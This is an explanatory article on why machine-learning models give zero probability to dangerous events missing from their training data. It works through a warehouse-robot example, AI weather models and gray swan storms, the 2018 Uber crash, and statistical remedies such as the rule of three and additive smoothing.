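# Overestimating the Probability of Dangerous Events That Never Occur in a Model's Training Data

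## The problem of a dangerous event the model has never seen

A machine-learning model that learns probabilities from examples will usually give an event that never occurs in them a probability of zero, or one too small to affect any decision. This is usually harmless, but if the event would kill or injure people, wrongly treating it as impossible can have very serious consequences. One response is to deliberately overestimate the probability of such events by replacing the zero with a higher number before the model is used. The idea draws on statistics, risk analysis, robust optimisation (choosing what works tolerably in the worst case considered), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and AI safety.

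### Training data and the real world

The *training distribution* is the process that produced the data or simulated experience from which a model learned. The *deployment distribution* covers the situations that arise when the model is used, with their real frequencies. Standard theory assumes the two are the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, calls this assumption a contract that training and test examples come from one distribution. Any departure from it is a *distribution shift*. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) formally defines this as a difference between the joint distributions of inputs and outputs in the training domain and the domain of use. A model that minimises its average error under the training distribution may do much worse under the deployment distribution.

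The shift can take several forms. The inputs may change while the rule connecting them to outcomes stays the same, as when a robot moves from bright aisles to dim ones. The outcomes may become more or less frequent. The rule itself may also change, as when the owner lays a smoother floor and the same braking command produces a longer stopping distance.

The *support* of a distribution is the set of events to which it gives a probability above zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that perfect behaviour on the training support need not constrain behaviour on the deployment support. If an event can occur in deployment but has zero probability in training, perfect behaviour in training gives no direct information about how the model will handle that event.

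A model is *calibrated* on a set of cases if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies in that set, so events given 10% happen about 10% of the time. A model that gives zero to an event that never happened in training is perfectly calibrated on its training data, at least for that event, but the zero may be badly wrong when the model is used.

*Expected loss* is the loss from each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability, summed over all outcomes. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) call this quantity "risk" and describe two ways that minimising the average loss over a training sample can fail. The sample may come from the wrong distribution, or it may come from the right one but contain nothing from large regions where events are rare. In those regions, the model's output depends entirely on its built-in assumptions about how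 to generalise, not on the true frequencies.

### A robot and a person on the floor

Suppose engineers train a warehouse robot in 30,000 runs, none of which includes a person lying on the floor. The robot's model gives that event a probability of zero. Before each run, the robot chooses between full speed and a slower speed. The penalty is 10 units for slowing down, because of the lost time, and 1,000,000 units for hitting a person. For simplicity, assume that a robot at full speed always hits a person lying in its path and that a slow one never does.

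The *break-even probability* is the probability at which the loss from taking a precaution equals the expected harm it prevents. Here it is 10 divided by 1,000,000, which is 0.00001, or one run in 100,000.

| Probability of a person on the floor | Expected loss at full speed | Cost of slowing down | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | Full speed |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 10 | Full speed |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 10 | Either |
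| 0.0001 | 100 | 10 | Slow down |

If the estimated probability of a collision is zero, the robot never slows down, even if the loss from a collision is a billion units, because a billion times zero is zero. It should slow down at any probability above 0.00001. If slowing down prevented only half of the collisions, this break-even probability would double to 0.00002, because a less effective precaution needs a higher probability to justify it.

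Designers of real driverless vehicles already have to plan for low obstacles in the path. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a test piece in both the American standard B56.5 and British Standard EN1525, a cylinder 200 mm across and 600 mm long that lies in front of the vehicle. Bostelman, Shackleford and colleagues (2012) say in *Safe Control of Manufacturing Vehicles Research Towards Standard Test Methods* that the standard test pieces represent humans. An industrial vehicle typically has a safety sensor wired straight into its drive that triggers a stop whatever a learned model predicts. That helps only if the sensor detects the person early enough. When Bostelman and colleagues moved test pieces into a vehicle's path at close range, its emergency stop always ended beyond the point of impact. A robot that comes round a rack at full speed may also be unable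 to stop in time, and the outcome then depends on the speed it chose beforehand.

The evidence from 30,000 clean runs that nobody lies on the floor is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a person lies in the path once in 50,000 runs, twice the break-even rate. The probability that 30,000 independent runs contain no such case is (1 − 0.00002)^30,000, or about 0.55. The engineers would therefore more likely than not see the same record as in the example, even though a robot that never slowed down would be making the wrong choice on every run.

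This calculation assumes no distribution shift. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), which deals with rare behaviour by a model itself, gives two reasons to care about behaviour that never arises in training, and both also apply to rare events in a warehouse. First, a system may handle far more cases in use than it did in training. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each make 100 runs a day would make 100,000 runs daily, and at one case in 50,000 it would come across two people on the floor every day. Second, distribution shift may make the event more common than it was in training. Hilton (2025) also stressed in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on rare catastrophic failures, that a shift can make such failures much more likely.

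Testing in simulation will not necessarily expose the problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the safety of world models, which are learned models that predict the consequences of a system's actions. It points out that a planner may find no safety violation in any of its simulated futures and still be unsafe, if the model omits the relevant event. It also warns that a collision-free score on a finite benchmark does not prove that the model represents every hazard. The robot's planner is working correctly when it compares an expected loss of zero with a loss of 10 and picks the smaller.

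### Why zero is worse than a very small number

The statistician Dennis Lindley coined the term *Cromwell's rule* for the advice to assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 only to statements that are logically false or true. The name comes from a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley advised giving some probability even to the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, even if only one in a million, because otherwise astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change your mind.

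The reason lies in Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that a person is lying in the robot's path, and E a camera reading that looks like a person. Then:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is the prior, the probability before the reading. If the prior is zero, the top of the fraction is zero however strongly the reading points to a person, so the revised probability is also zero. That zero becomes the prior for the next reading, so later readings can't raise it either. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* makes the same point with odds. To update, one multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Prior odds of 0 : 1 multiplied by any finite ratio are still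 0 : 1.

Suppose instead that the robot's prior is one in a million, which is ten times too low to make it slow down without further evidence. If the camera reading is 1,000 times more probable when a person is there than when nobody is, the odds rise from 1 : 999,999 to 1,000 : 999,999, a probability of about 0.001. The expected loss is then about 1,000 units at full speed and 10 for slowing down, so the robot slows. With a prior of zero, it would continue at full speed after this reading and any number of others like it. A small positive prior is therefore useful even when it is too small to trigger any precaution, because later evidence can raise it.

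Cromwell's rule in its strict form concerns only exact zeros, which neural networks seldom produce, but a tiny probability can have the same effect in practice. From a prior of one in a trillion, the same camera reading would raise the probability only to one in a billion, and the expected loss at full speed would be a thousandth of a unit. The term *learned zero* therefore covers any probability that is zero, or too small to affect any decision, that a model gives an event because the event was absent from its training data. (A *true zero* belongs to an event that cannot happen, and is correct.) Retraining can undo a learned zero because it produces a new estimate that does not depend on the old one. But if the new data have to come from the warehouse, they can include the event only after someone has been lying on the floor there.

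The difference between zero and a small probability also matters when forecasters score their predictions afterward. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) defines the *logarithmic score* as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.5 scores 1, a forecast of 0.00001 scores about 16.6, and each halving of the probability adds 1. A forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty, and good forecasts elsewhere cannot make up for it, because an average that includes one infinite penalty is itself infinite. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses the opposite sign, so the same forecast scores minus infinity.

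That penalty applies only if the event occurs, and it never did in the robot's training. Over 30,000 runs with nobody on the floor, a model that kept the probability at 0.00001 would receive a total penalty of about 0.43, while a model that kept it at zero would receive none. The score therefore slightly favours a probability of zero during training, even though the penalty for zero is unlimited if the event occurs in the real world.

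Infinite penalties are also awkward to train with. *AlphaBet* (2026), a work on training language models to forecast events, considers a logarithmic score that treats any probability below 0.001 as if it were 0.001. This makes the penalty finite, but the score is no longer *proper*, meaning that an honest forecast doesn't always get the best expected score. A forecaster might believe, for example, that an event has a probability of 0.0005. If they state zero instead, they get the same score if the event happens and a slightly better one if it doesn't. The score therefore encourages forecasts of zero, which a *minimum probability* applied to the forecast itself would rule out.

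The Brier score, which *AlphaBet* uses in its experiments, needs no such floor. For a single yes-or-no event, it can be written as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score stays finite and proper, but it barely differs between forecasts that would lead the robot to different decisions. When there is a person on the floor, a forecast of zero scores 1 and a forecast at the break-even probability scores 0.99998.

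### The proposal

When engineers deploy a model, they should raise its probability for highly damaging events that never occurred in training. In the warehouse, they would replace the learned probability of zero that a person is on the floor with a positive minimum. The robot slows down if that minimum is above 0.00001. The main objection is that a deliberately raised probability is no longer calibrated and may make the system too cautious to use.

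The proposal deliberately overestimates the probability of dangerous unseen events but not harmless ones, because of how the break-even calculation works out for each. Suppose the training runs also contained no crumpled cardboard boxes, and that driving over one does 5 units of damage. Slowing down loses 10 units, so the break-even probability is 10 divided by 5, which is 2. No probability can be that high, so no estimate of how often boxes turn up could make slowing down worthwhile. But hitting a person on the floor does as much harm as 100,000 needless slowdowns.

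Raising the probability of every unseen event would also distort the model's other predictions. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes must add up to 1, and countless kinds of event have never happened in a warehouse. If the model assigns a probability of 0.0001 to each of 10,000 such mutually exclusive events, no probability is left for the ordinary run in which the robot delivers its load.

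Safety engineering makes a similar distinction. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) excludes undesired outcomes of no consequence from the concept of safety, and contrasts medical diagnosis and prison sentencing with a streaming service choosing how much to compress its video. Varshney and Alemzadeh count an unwanted outcome as a harm only when its cost passes some threshold. That threshold can't be set from data alone. They note that the public tolerates hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles but only tens in commercial aircraft. Someone therefore has to decide which unseen events are harmful enough to have their probabilities raised.

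## Finding out why the model gives zero

The right replacement for a zero depends on how the zero arose. More runs will help if the warehouse robot's 30,000 runs were too few to include a person on the floor, but not if the engineers ran them in a simulator that has no figure of a person lying down. The zero can also come from a design decision, from the robot forgetting something it learned early, or from the way its model represents obstacles. Sometimes the event really can't happen, and raising its probability only makes the robot slower.

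### Too few examples

Engineers can test for this cause by reusing the calculation for the 30,000 clean runs. It gives the probability that a record of that length would be clean if the event happened exactly at the break-even rate. Here that probability is about 74%, so the clean record is only weak evidence that the event is rarer than that rate. If the probability were 1%, engineers could reasonably start to treat the event as rarer.

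The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If all 30,000 took place in the same fortnight, with the same ten healthy workers on shift, they provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent runs would.

A forecast can also give zero because it comes from too few model runs. Weather forecasters often run a model dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions, a set of runs called an *ensemble*, and use the share of runs that produce an event as its probability. With 50 runs, the smallest share above zero is 2%, and an event with a true probability of 1% will be missing from all 50 about 61% of the time.

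The closest documented case of a model with too few examples also comes from weather forecasting. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reassessed Pangu-Weather, a Chinese AI weather model, on unusual typhoon tracks from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better overall than physics-based models, but it predicted sudden turns poorly, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Observers have rarely recorded such turns, so the model had some examples to learn from, but not many.

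More data from the same source should reduce this kind of error. In the meantime, engineers can set a minimum probability based on the size of their current sample.

### Events missing from the data or the simulator

More data from the same source can't help if the source never produces the event. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created this situation by deleting the strongest storms from an AI weather model's training data. A *gray swan* here is a weather event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

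Their model, FourCastNet, predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the step to look further. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Sun and colleagues used the years 1979 to 2015 and measured a storm's strength by its lowest air pressure at sea level, where lower means stronger. They then prepared five training sets:

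- the full data;
- the data without any sample in which pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above on the five-step hurricane scale, and a quarter of the samples;
- a control set that was equally small but kept every strong storm;
- the data without strong storms in the Western Pacific only;
- the data without strong storms in the North Atlantic only.

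Sun and colleagues trained five models on each set from different random starting weights, 25 in all. They tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, defined as storms whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Each model made 51 forecasts of each storm from slightly different starting conditions, so each training set yielded 5,100 forecasts. They ran the test twice, with forecasts starting one day before the storm's pressure passed 988 hPa and then one day after.

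Hurricane Lee, in 2023, is a typical case. In almost all the forecasts from the full and control models, Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa. In every forecast from the models trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and then slowly recovered, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Across the 20 storms, these models predicted some strengthening until the pressure neared 988 hPa, the limit of their tropical training data, and almost none after that. When a storm was already past that limit at the start of a forecast, they predicted that it would weaken.

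None of their forecasts reached the lowest pressures that occurred. A few fell to 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down. If the share of realistic forecasts is taken as a probability, these models had learned to give zero probability to the storms that did the most damage. Sun and colleagues call the result a false negative, the worst kind of error for a warning system. The forecast was for a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in it indicated a problem.

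Sample size doesn't explain the fault, because the control models had as little training data as the models without strong storms and did about as well as those trained on the full dataset. The usual quality checks would not have revealed the fault either, because the models without strong storms matched the others on global weather, weaker storms and storm tracks.

These models' training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but those storms get their energy in a different way and have a different relation between wind and pressure, and they didn't help. Strong tropical storms from another ocean did help. The models that lacked only Western Pacific storms predicted strengthening for all 13 Category 5 storms they were tested on there, and for 3 of them did about as well as models with the full data. The models that lacked only North Atlantic storms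 also did much better than those with no strong tropical storms at all, though both groups fell short of the full models. For the warehouse, this suggests that footage of people lying on the floor of a different building might be useful, while footage of low boxes in the same building might not.

Giving rare examples more weight, a common remedy for unbalanced data, does nothing when there are no examples to weight. Sun and colleagues therefore discuss adding synthetic storms, preferably from physics-based models, because nobody had yet shown that generative AI models can produce realistic extremes stronger than those in their training data. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) start from a real storm and search for small changes to the initial weather that would have made it far more dangerous. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, but their altered version turns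 west, much as Hurricane Sandy did when it struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure falls more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They found similar solutions for four other Atlantic hurricanes. Such storms can serve as training data, but they can only be as realistic as the weather model that produced them.

Sun and colleagues expected other AI weather models to share FourCastNet's limitation because they learn in much the same way. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested models on records that had occurred naturally. They collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a point on the map went beyond its extreme for that calendar month in 1979–2017. They found 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, although a single heatwave can account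 for many of them. The AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi mostly forecast ordinary days better than HRES, the leading physics-based model, but HRES had smaller errors on records at almost every forecast range. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit. KIT (2026), the German institute where Zhang works, said possible remedies include adding simulated extremes to the training data, using training methods from extreme-value statistics, and building hybrid models.

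Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that this comparison isn't like for like. The AI models in Zhang's study each issue a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, which pulls the forecast toward the average of the possible outcomes and away from the extremes. HRES simulates one possible outcome, which can be extreme. Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, using heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures lay above every member of the physics-based ensemble, so counting members would have given them a probability of zero. For two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the figures were 9–17% and 11–21%.

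These results depend partly on the choice of reference data. The physics-based ensemble sometimes did better when measured against ERA5. The AI ensembles again did better when measured against readings from 5,778 weather stations, but about half of the station records still exceeded the values from every AI ensemble member.

Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits on what AI models can forecast beyond their training data. Their records are also local, and a record temperature in London can be normal for a July afternoon in Seville. A model may therefore have learned from similar heat elsewhere, much as FourCastNet learned from storms in another ocean. Sun and colleagues removed a whole class of event from the training data for the entire tropics, which is closer to the robot's situation if nobody lies on the floor in any of its training data. Their experiment is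 still the clearest evidence of how excluding an event affects a model, even though AI now forecasts hurricanes well in general. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that the best AI ensemble forecast the tracks of about 90% of the 2025 storms they scored better than the physics-based ensemble did, but still underestimated peak winds.

Engineers can test for this cause by checking whether the data was filtered and by trying to produce the event in the simulator. If they can't place a person on the simulated floor, the robot's estimate of zero comes from a limitation of the simulator.

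### Design omissions

Some zeros come from a model's designers rather than its data. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Uber's software sorted each object into a category and used the category to assign it a likely goal. For a vehicle in a lane, for example, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could still predict a crossing from a person's measured speed if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

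The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and at every switch it discarded the record of where she had been. It assumed that an object classified as "other" was stationary, and that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along the lane next to the car's. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, it did not predict that she would be in the car's path, although she had been walking toward it all along.

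The software finally predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had added a delay for this situation, which the NTSB report calls *action suppression*. For one second the car would not brake while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told the investigators it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator got no alert when the delay began, and she had been looking down at a phone streaming a television show. In that second the car travelled about 19 metres. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

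Raising a probability would have solved only part of the problem. If the software had given every object near the road a small chance of crossing it, the car could have slowed several seconds earlier. But during the last second the prediction was already correct, and the delay kept the car from acting on it. The Volvo's factory-fitted collision avoidance system could not intervene either, because it switched off whenever Uber's software was being tested.

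More data might not have exposed the omission. The crash history of that stretch of road listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries in ten years, so a risk model trained on it would also have given zero. But a one-day count after the crash found 66 pedestrians there, on a day with a musical event nearby. Engineers have to follow the event through the software from detection to action to find such a gap, checking that each stage has some way to handle it. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its category changes, and to brake as hard as the system allows even when braking can only reduce the force of a crash.

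### Dangers the agent has learned to avoid

A reinforcement-learning agent largely produces its own training data, because its actions affect what it encounters. Once it has learned to avoid a danger, it stops producing examples of that danger. Suppose engineers first train the warehouse robot with dummies on the floor, and it learns to slow down at blind corners. Its later runs contain no collisions there. If those runs make up most of the training data, the model may treat the corners as safe and let the robot speed up again.

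*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies this cycle in deep Q-networks, an early type of agent whose neural network estimates the total future reward from each action. The network trains on a store of past experience, usually the most recent. When newer experience replaces the last catastrophes in the store, the network no longer trains on the examples that kept its estimates low for the actions that led to them, and the agent gradually returns to those actions. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember that it shouldn't. A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty leaves the store along with the example.

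Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the last few states before it go into a permanent danger store and the earlier ones into a safe store. The fear network trains on equal numbers from each. The agent then learns from this target, in place of the usual reward estimate:

target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

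Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the best estimated future reward from that state. F(s′) is the fear network's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and λ is the weight given to that estimate.

This network overestimates danger by design, because half of its training examples are dangerous and almost none of the agent's real experience is. If one state in 1,000 is dangerous, and a view is equally common before catastrophes and at safe moments, the true probability of danger given that view is 0.001. A network trained on equal numbers of dangerous and safe examples will estimate about 0.5. Lipton and colleagues use the estimate only as a penalty, so it doesn't need to be calibrated.

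They also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy enters danger states with a probability of at most ε, training with an accurate fear network lowers the average reward by at most λε. With λ = 5 and ε = 0.001, the reduction is at most 0.005. The bound is small only if good behaviour rarely requires going near the danger, so it guarantees little for a robot whose job is to work next to people.

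In simple test environments, agents with the fear network kept avoiding catastrophe for as long as training continued, while ordinary agents kept returning to it. In the Atari game Asteroids, where a lost life counted as a catastrophe, agents with the fear network scored higher and lost fewer lives. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) presents a related method. But the fear network can only learn from a catastrophe that has happened at least once, so it helps when an agent has forgotten a danger but not when the danger is new.

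Engineers can check whether the model has forgotten the event by searching for it in the complete training log, including the parts that training no longer uses. They can also compare early and late versions of the model. If an early version gave the event a substantial probability and the final one gives zero, while the warehouse has stayed the same, the model has probably forgotten it.

### Events the model cannot describe

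A model can give a probability only to events it can represent. Suppose a machine is trained to sort objects, and every red object in its training data is a smooth cube containing palladium, while every blue one is a furry egg containing vanadium. The machine earns a point for each red cube it puts in the right bin. It could learn to look for red objects, cubes or smooth surfaces, and any of these rules would earn full marks.

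Then a furry red egg appears. It belongs with the cubes under the colour rule, but not under the other two. Training can't settle which rule is right, because the rules differ only on objects that had zero probability in the training distribution. In AI safety, *model splintering* happens when a more detailed description of the world breaks up a concept that used to be clear.

The robot can have the same problem with people. Everyone in its training data was upright, so "a person" and "something tall that moves" described the same cases. If its model records only an obstacle's height and speed, it can't distinguish someone lying still from a low box, so the engineers can't set a minimum probability specifically for a person on the floor. They have to add a feature, such as body heat, or set the minimum for something the model can represent, such as any low obstacle it can't identify.

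One way to measure how badly a goal has splintered is to list the simple rules that fit the training data, give them weights that add up to 1, and compare two scores. The first is the weighted average of the highest scores the machine could get by pursuing each rule alone. The second is the highest weighted average score it could get with a single plan. The difference is what the machine loses by having to compromise. Suppose the colour rule and the shape rule each have a weight of one half, and the machine can collect either 100 red eggs or 100 blue cubes. Each rule alone allows a score of 100, but any single plan scores 50 on average, so the loss is 50. If the machine can collect 100 red cubes instead, it satisfies both rules and loses nothing. When the loss is large, it makes sense for the machine to ask a person for guidance or to act on the least favourable rule.

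Leaving the training distribution is different from refining a model, however, and each can happen without the other. An image classifier that has trained only on black cats and white dogs, and has learned to go by colour, will probably answer "dog" when shown a white cat. The white cat is well outside the training distribution, but nobody has refined the classifier's model, because its inputs and categories are the same as before. Engineers can also refine the sorting machine's model by adding a sensor for palladium while the objects on the belt stay the same. A system can guard against the classifier's problem by detecting unfamiliar inputs, but guarding against splintering requires checking what the old labels refer to each time someone adds a feature.

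We can also test which cause applies by comparing the model's inputs in two situations that differ only in the dangerous event. A white cat and a white dog produce different pixels, so the classifier's mistake comes from its training data, and better examples could correct it. If a person on the floor and a low box produce identical inputs, the robot can't learn to tell them apart from any number of examples.

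### Zeros that are correct

If the robot's motor cannot drive it faster than 2 metres per second, a model is right to give zero probability to a collision at 10 metres per second. This is a true zero, and raising it would only make the robot stop needlessly. The evidence for it is the motor's speed limit, which the engineers would have even if they had never run the robot.

Many probabilities that seem to be truly zero depend on something that can fail. Suppose the robot works inside a locked cage and its power cuts out when the gate opens. The probability of a person on the floor is at least the probability that the cut-off fails while someone is inside. Engineers who want to keep the zero have to estimate that failure rate, and the robot's clean runs provide little evidence about it.

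A perfect training record doesn't prove a true zero, even when the deployment distribution is the same as the training distribution. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained deep Q-networks on five-by-five grids, each with one goal and one square of lava. An agent gained a point for reaching the goal and lost one for entering the lava. In the harder version, it could see only the squares around it and had to uncover the map as it moved. Agents that performed perfectly on their training grids still walked into lava on new grids from the same distribution, even after training on 1,000 grids. An earlier study that they cite achieved perfect generalisation in similar grids, but it trained on 10,000 of them.

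These agents had met lava many times in training, so the experiment tested them on a familiar danger in unfamiliar places. That makes the failure more worrying for events that never occurred in training at all. Averaging the reward estimates of nine separately trained agents reduced the failure, because a single agent's badly wrong estimate then counted for less. Adding a classifier that blocked any move whose predicted chance of ending in lava was above 50% also reduced it. However, with more than 100 training grids, agents with the classifier reached the goal less often than ordinary ones, possibly because it blocked too many safe moves.

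Neither the averaging nor a similar voting method helped much in CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent jumps over lava and can't change course in mid-air. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the study, suspects that combining several agents made the choice of action inconsistent from one step to the next. Disagreement among the agents helped predict a fall one step ahead when they had trained on only 10 levels, but one step would give a person little time to intervene. It was less useful for predictions ten steps ahead or after more training.

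Models also make the opposite error and give a high probability to things that cannot happen. Suppose half the obstacles in a warehouse are boxes 0.3 metres high and half are people 1.7 metres tall. A single bell curve fitted to these heights has an average of 1 metre and a standard deviation of 0.7 metres. The curve peaks at 1 metre, where there are no obstacles, and its density there is about 65% higher than at either real height.

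Modern *generative models*, which learn a distribution in order to produce new examples from it, are far more flexible than a bell curve. But training them on the logarithmic score penalizes them much more for missing real examples than for giving some probability to impossible outcomes. Spreading 1% of the probability over things that can't happen, at the expense of everything else, adds only about 0.0145 to the penalty for each real example, while giving zero probability to a single real example makes the penalty infinite.

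Forecasts contain errors of this sort too. Near the centres of strong storms, FourCastNet produced combinations of wind and pressure that violate a basic physical balance, whether or not its training data included strong storms. Wessel and colleagues also corrected the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical method that assumes a bell curve. The corrected forecasts overestimated the probability of heat records, which occurred only 72% as often as predicted. So a model's probability, whether high or zero, doesn't establish whether an event is possible.

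### Choosing a remedy

A zero can have several causes at once. The warehouse simulator may contain nobody lying down, and the robot's model may also have no way to represent such a person, in which case the model will still give zero if only the simulator is corrected. Reading the design and the data filters takes less work than doing more runs, so it makes sense to do that first.

| Cause | Test | Remedy |
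|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Calculate how often a record of this length would be clean at the break-even rate | Collect more data, or set a minimum from the sample size |
| Gap in the data or simulator | Look for filters, and try to make the simulator produce the event | Add examples from similar settings or realistic synthetic ones |
| Design omission | Follow the event through the software from detection to action | Change the design |
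| Forgotten danger | Search the full training log and compare early and late versions of the model | Keep dangerous examples in a permanent store |
| No feature for the event | Compare the model's inputs with and without the event | Add a feature or sensor, or set the minimum on a broader event |
| Impossible event | Identify what rules it out and how that could fail | Keep the zero if nothing plausible could make it wrong |

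## Setting a minimum probability from the amount of data

The estimates below assume that the deployed robot will work on the same floor and among the same people as in training, and that each run is independent of the others. If conditions change, distribution shift can make all of these estimates too low. The engineers have 30,000 runs with nobody on the floor and want a probability to replace the model's zero. Common ways of estimating it from the number of runs give answers from about one run in 60,000 to one in 10,000, all above the break-even probability of one in 100,000.

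### The rule of three

If a person lies in the path with probability p, the probability that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The *rule of three* finds the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and:

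p ≈ 3/n

Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, derives the rule this way. For 30,000 clean runs, the rule gives a bound of 3/30,000, or 0.0001. This is ten times the break-even probability, so the robot slows down. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so lowering it to break-even would take about 300,000 clean runs.

Doctors have the same problem when a trial records no cases of a side effect. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic discussion of it in 1983. They stressed that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero. If none of 300 patients suffers liver failure, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100.

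The 0.0001 is an upper bound, so the true probability may be far lower. The 95% means that if the true probability were above 0.0001, fewer than 5% of records this long would contain no events. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the true probability is below 0.0001, because calculating that chance requires a prior.

The 95% level is only a convention. A 99% bound is about 4.6/n, or 0.00015 for the robot, and a 50% bound is about 0.7/n, or 0.000023. Both are above break-even. The bound falls to break-even only at 26% confidence, so the robot should slow down at any confidence level engineers would normally accept.

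### The rule of succession and additive smoothing

Engineers who want an average rather than an upper bound can use the *rule of succession*, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After n clean runs, Bayes' theorem weights each value of p by (1 − p)^n, the probability of a clean record at that value. The average value of p is then:

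∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The denominator equals 1/(n + 1) and the numerator equals 1/[(n + 1)(n + 2)], so their ratio is 1/(n + 2). For the robot, this is 1/30,002, or about 0.000033.

The engineers would get the same number by adding two imaginary runs to the log, one with a person on the floor and one without. *Additive smoothing* generalises this trick. It adds a *pseudocount* α to each of k possible outcomes, so that an outcome seen c times in n runs has an estimated probability of:

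(c + α) / (n + αk)

With two outcomes and a pseudocount of 1, this is the rule of succession. Another common choice is a pseudocount of one half, which corresponds to the Jeffreys prior and halves the robot's estimate. When c is zero and n is large, the estimate is almost exactly α/n, so it is proportional to the pseudocount α, which the engineers chose before the first run. The robot slows down only if they chose a pseudocount above about 0.3.

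| Method | Minimum after 30,000 clean runs | Clean runs needed to reach break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudocount of 0.1 | 0.0000033 | 10,000 |
| Pseudocount of 0.5 | 0.000017 | 50,000 |
| Pseudocount of 1 (rule of succession) | 0.000033 | 100,000 |
| Rule of three (95% bound) | 0.0001 | 300,000 |
| 99% bound | 0.00015 | 460,000 |

Before the first run, the uniform prior implies a 50% chance of finding someone on the warehouse floor, which is implausibly high. Evidence from a similar warehouse makes a better prior. If that warehouse had one case in 20,000 runs, and the engineers consider those runs fully relevant, they can pool the two records and estimate the probability as 1/50,000, or 0.00002. Laplace recognized that his own rule had limits. From 5,000 years of sunrises, it gives odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that the sun will rise tomorrow, but he added that the odds are far greater for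 someone who understands what causes the sunrise.

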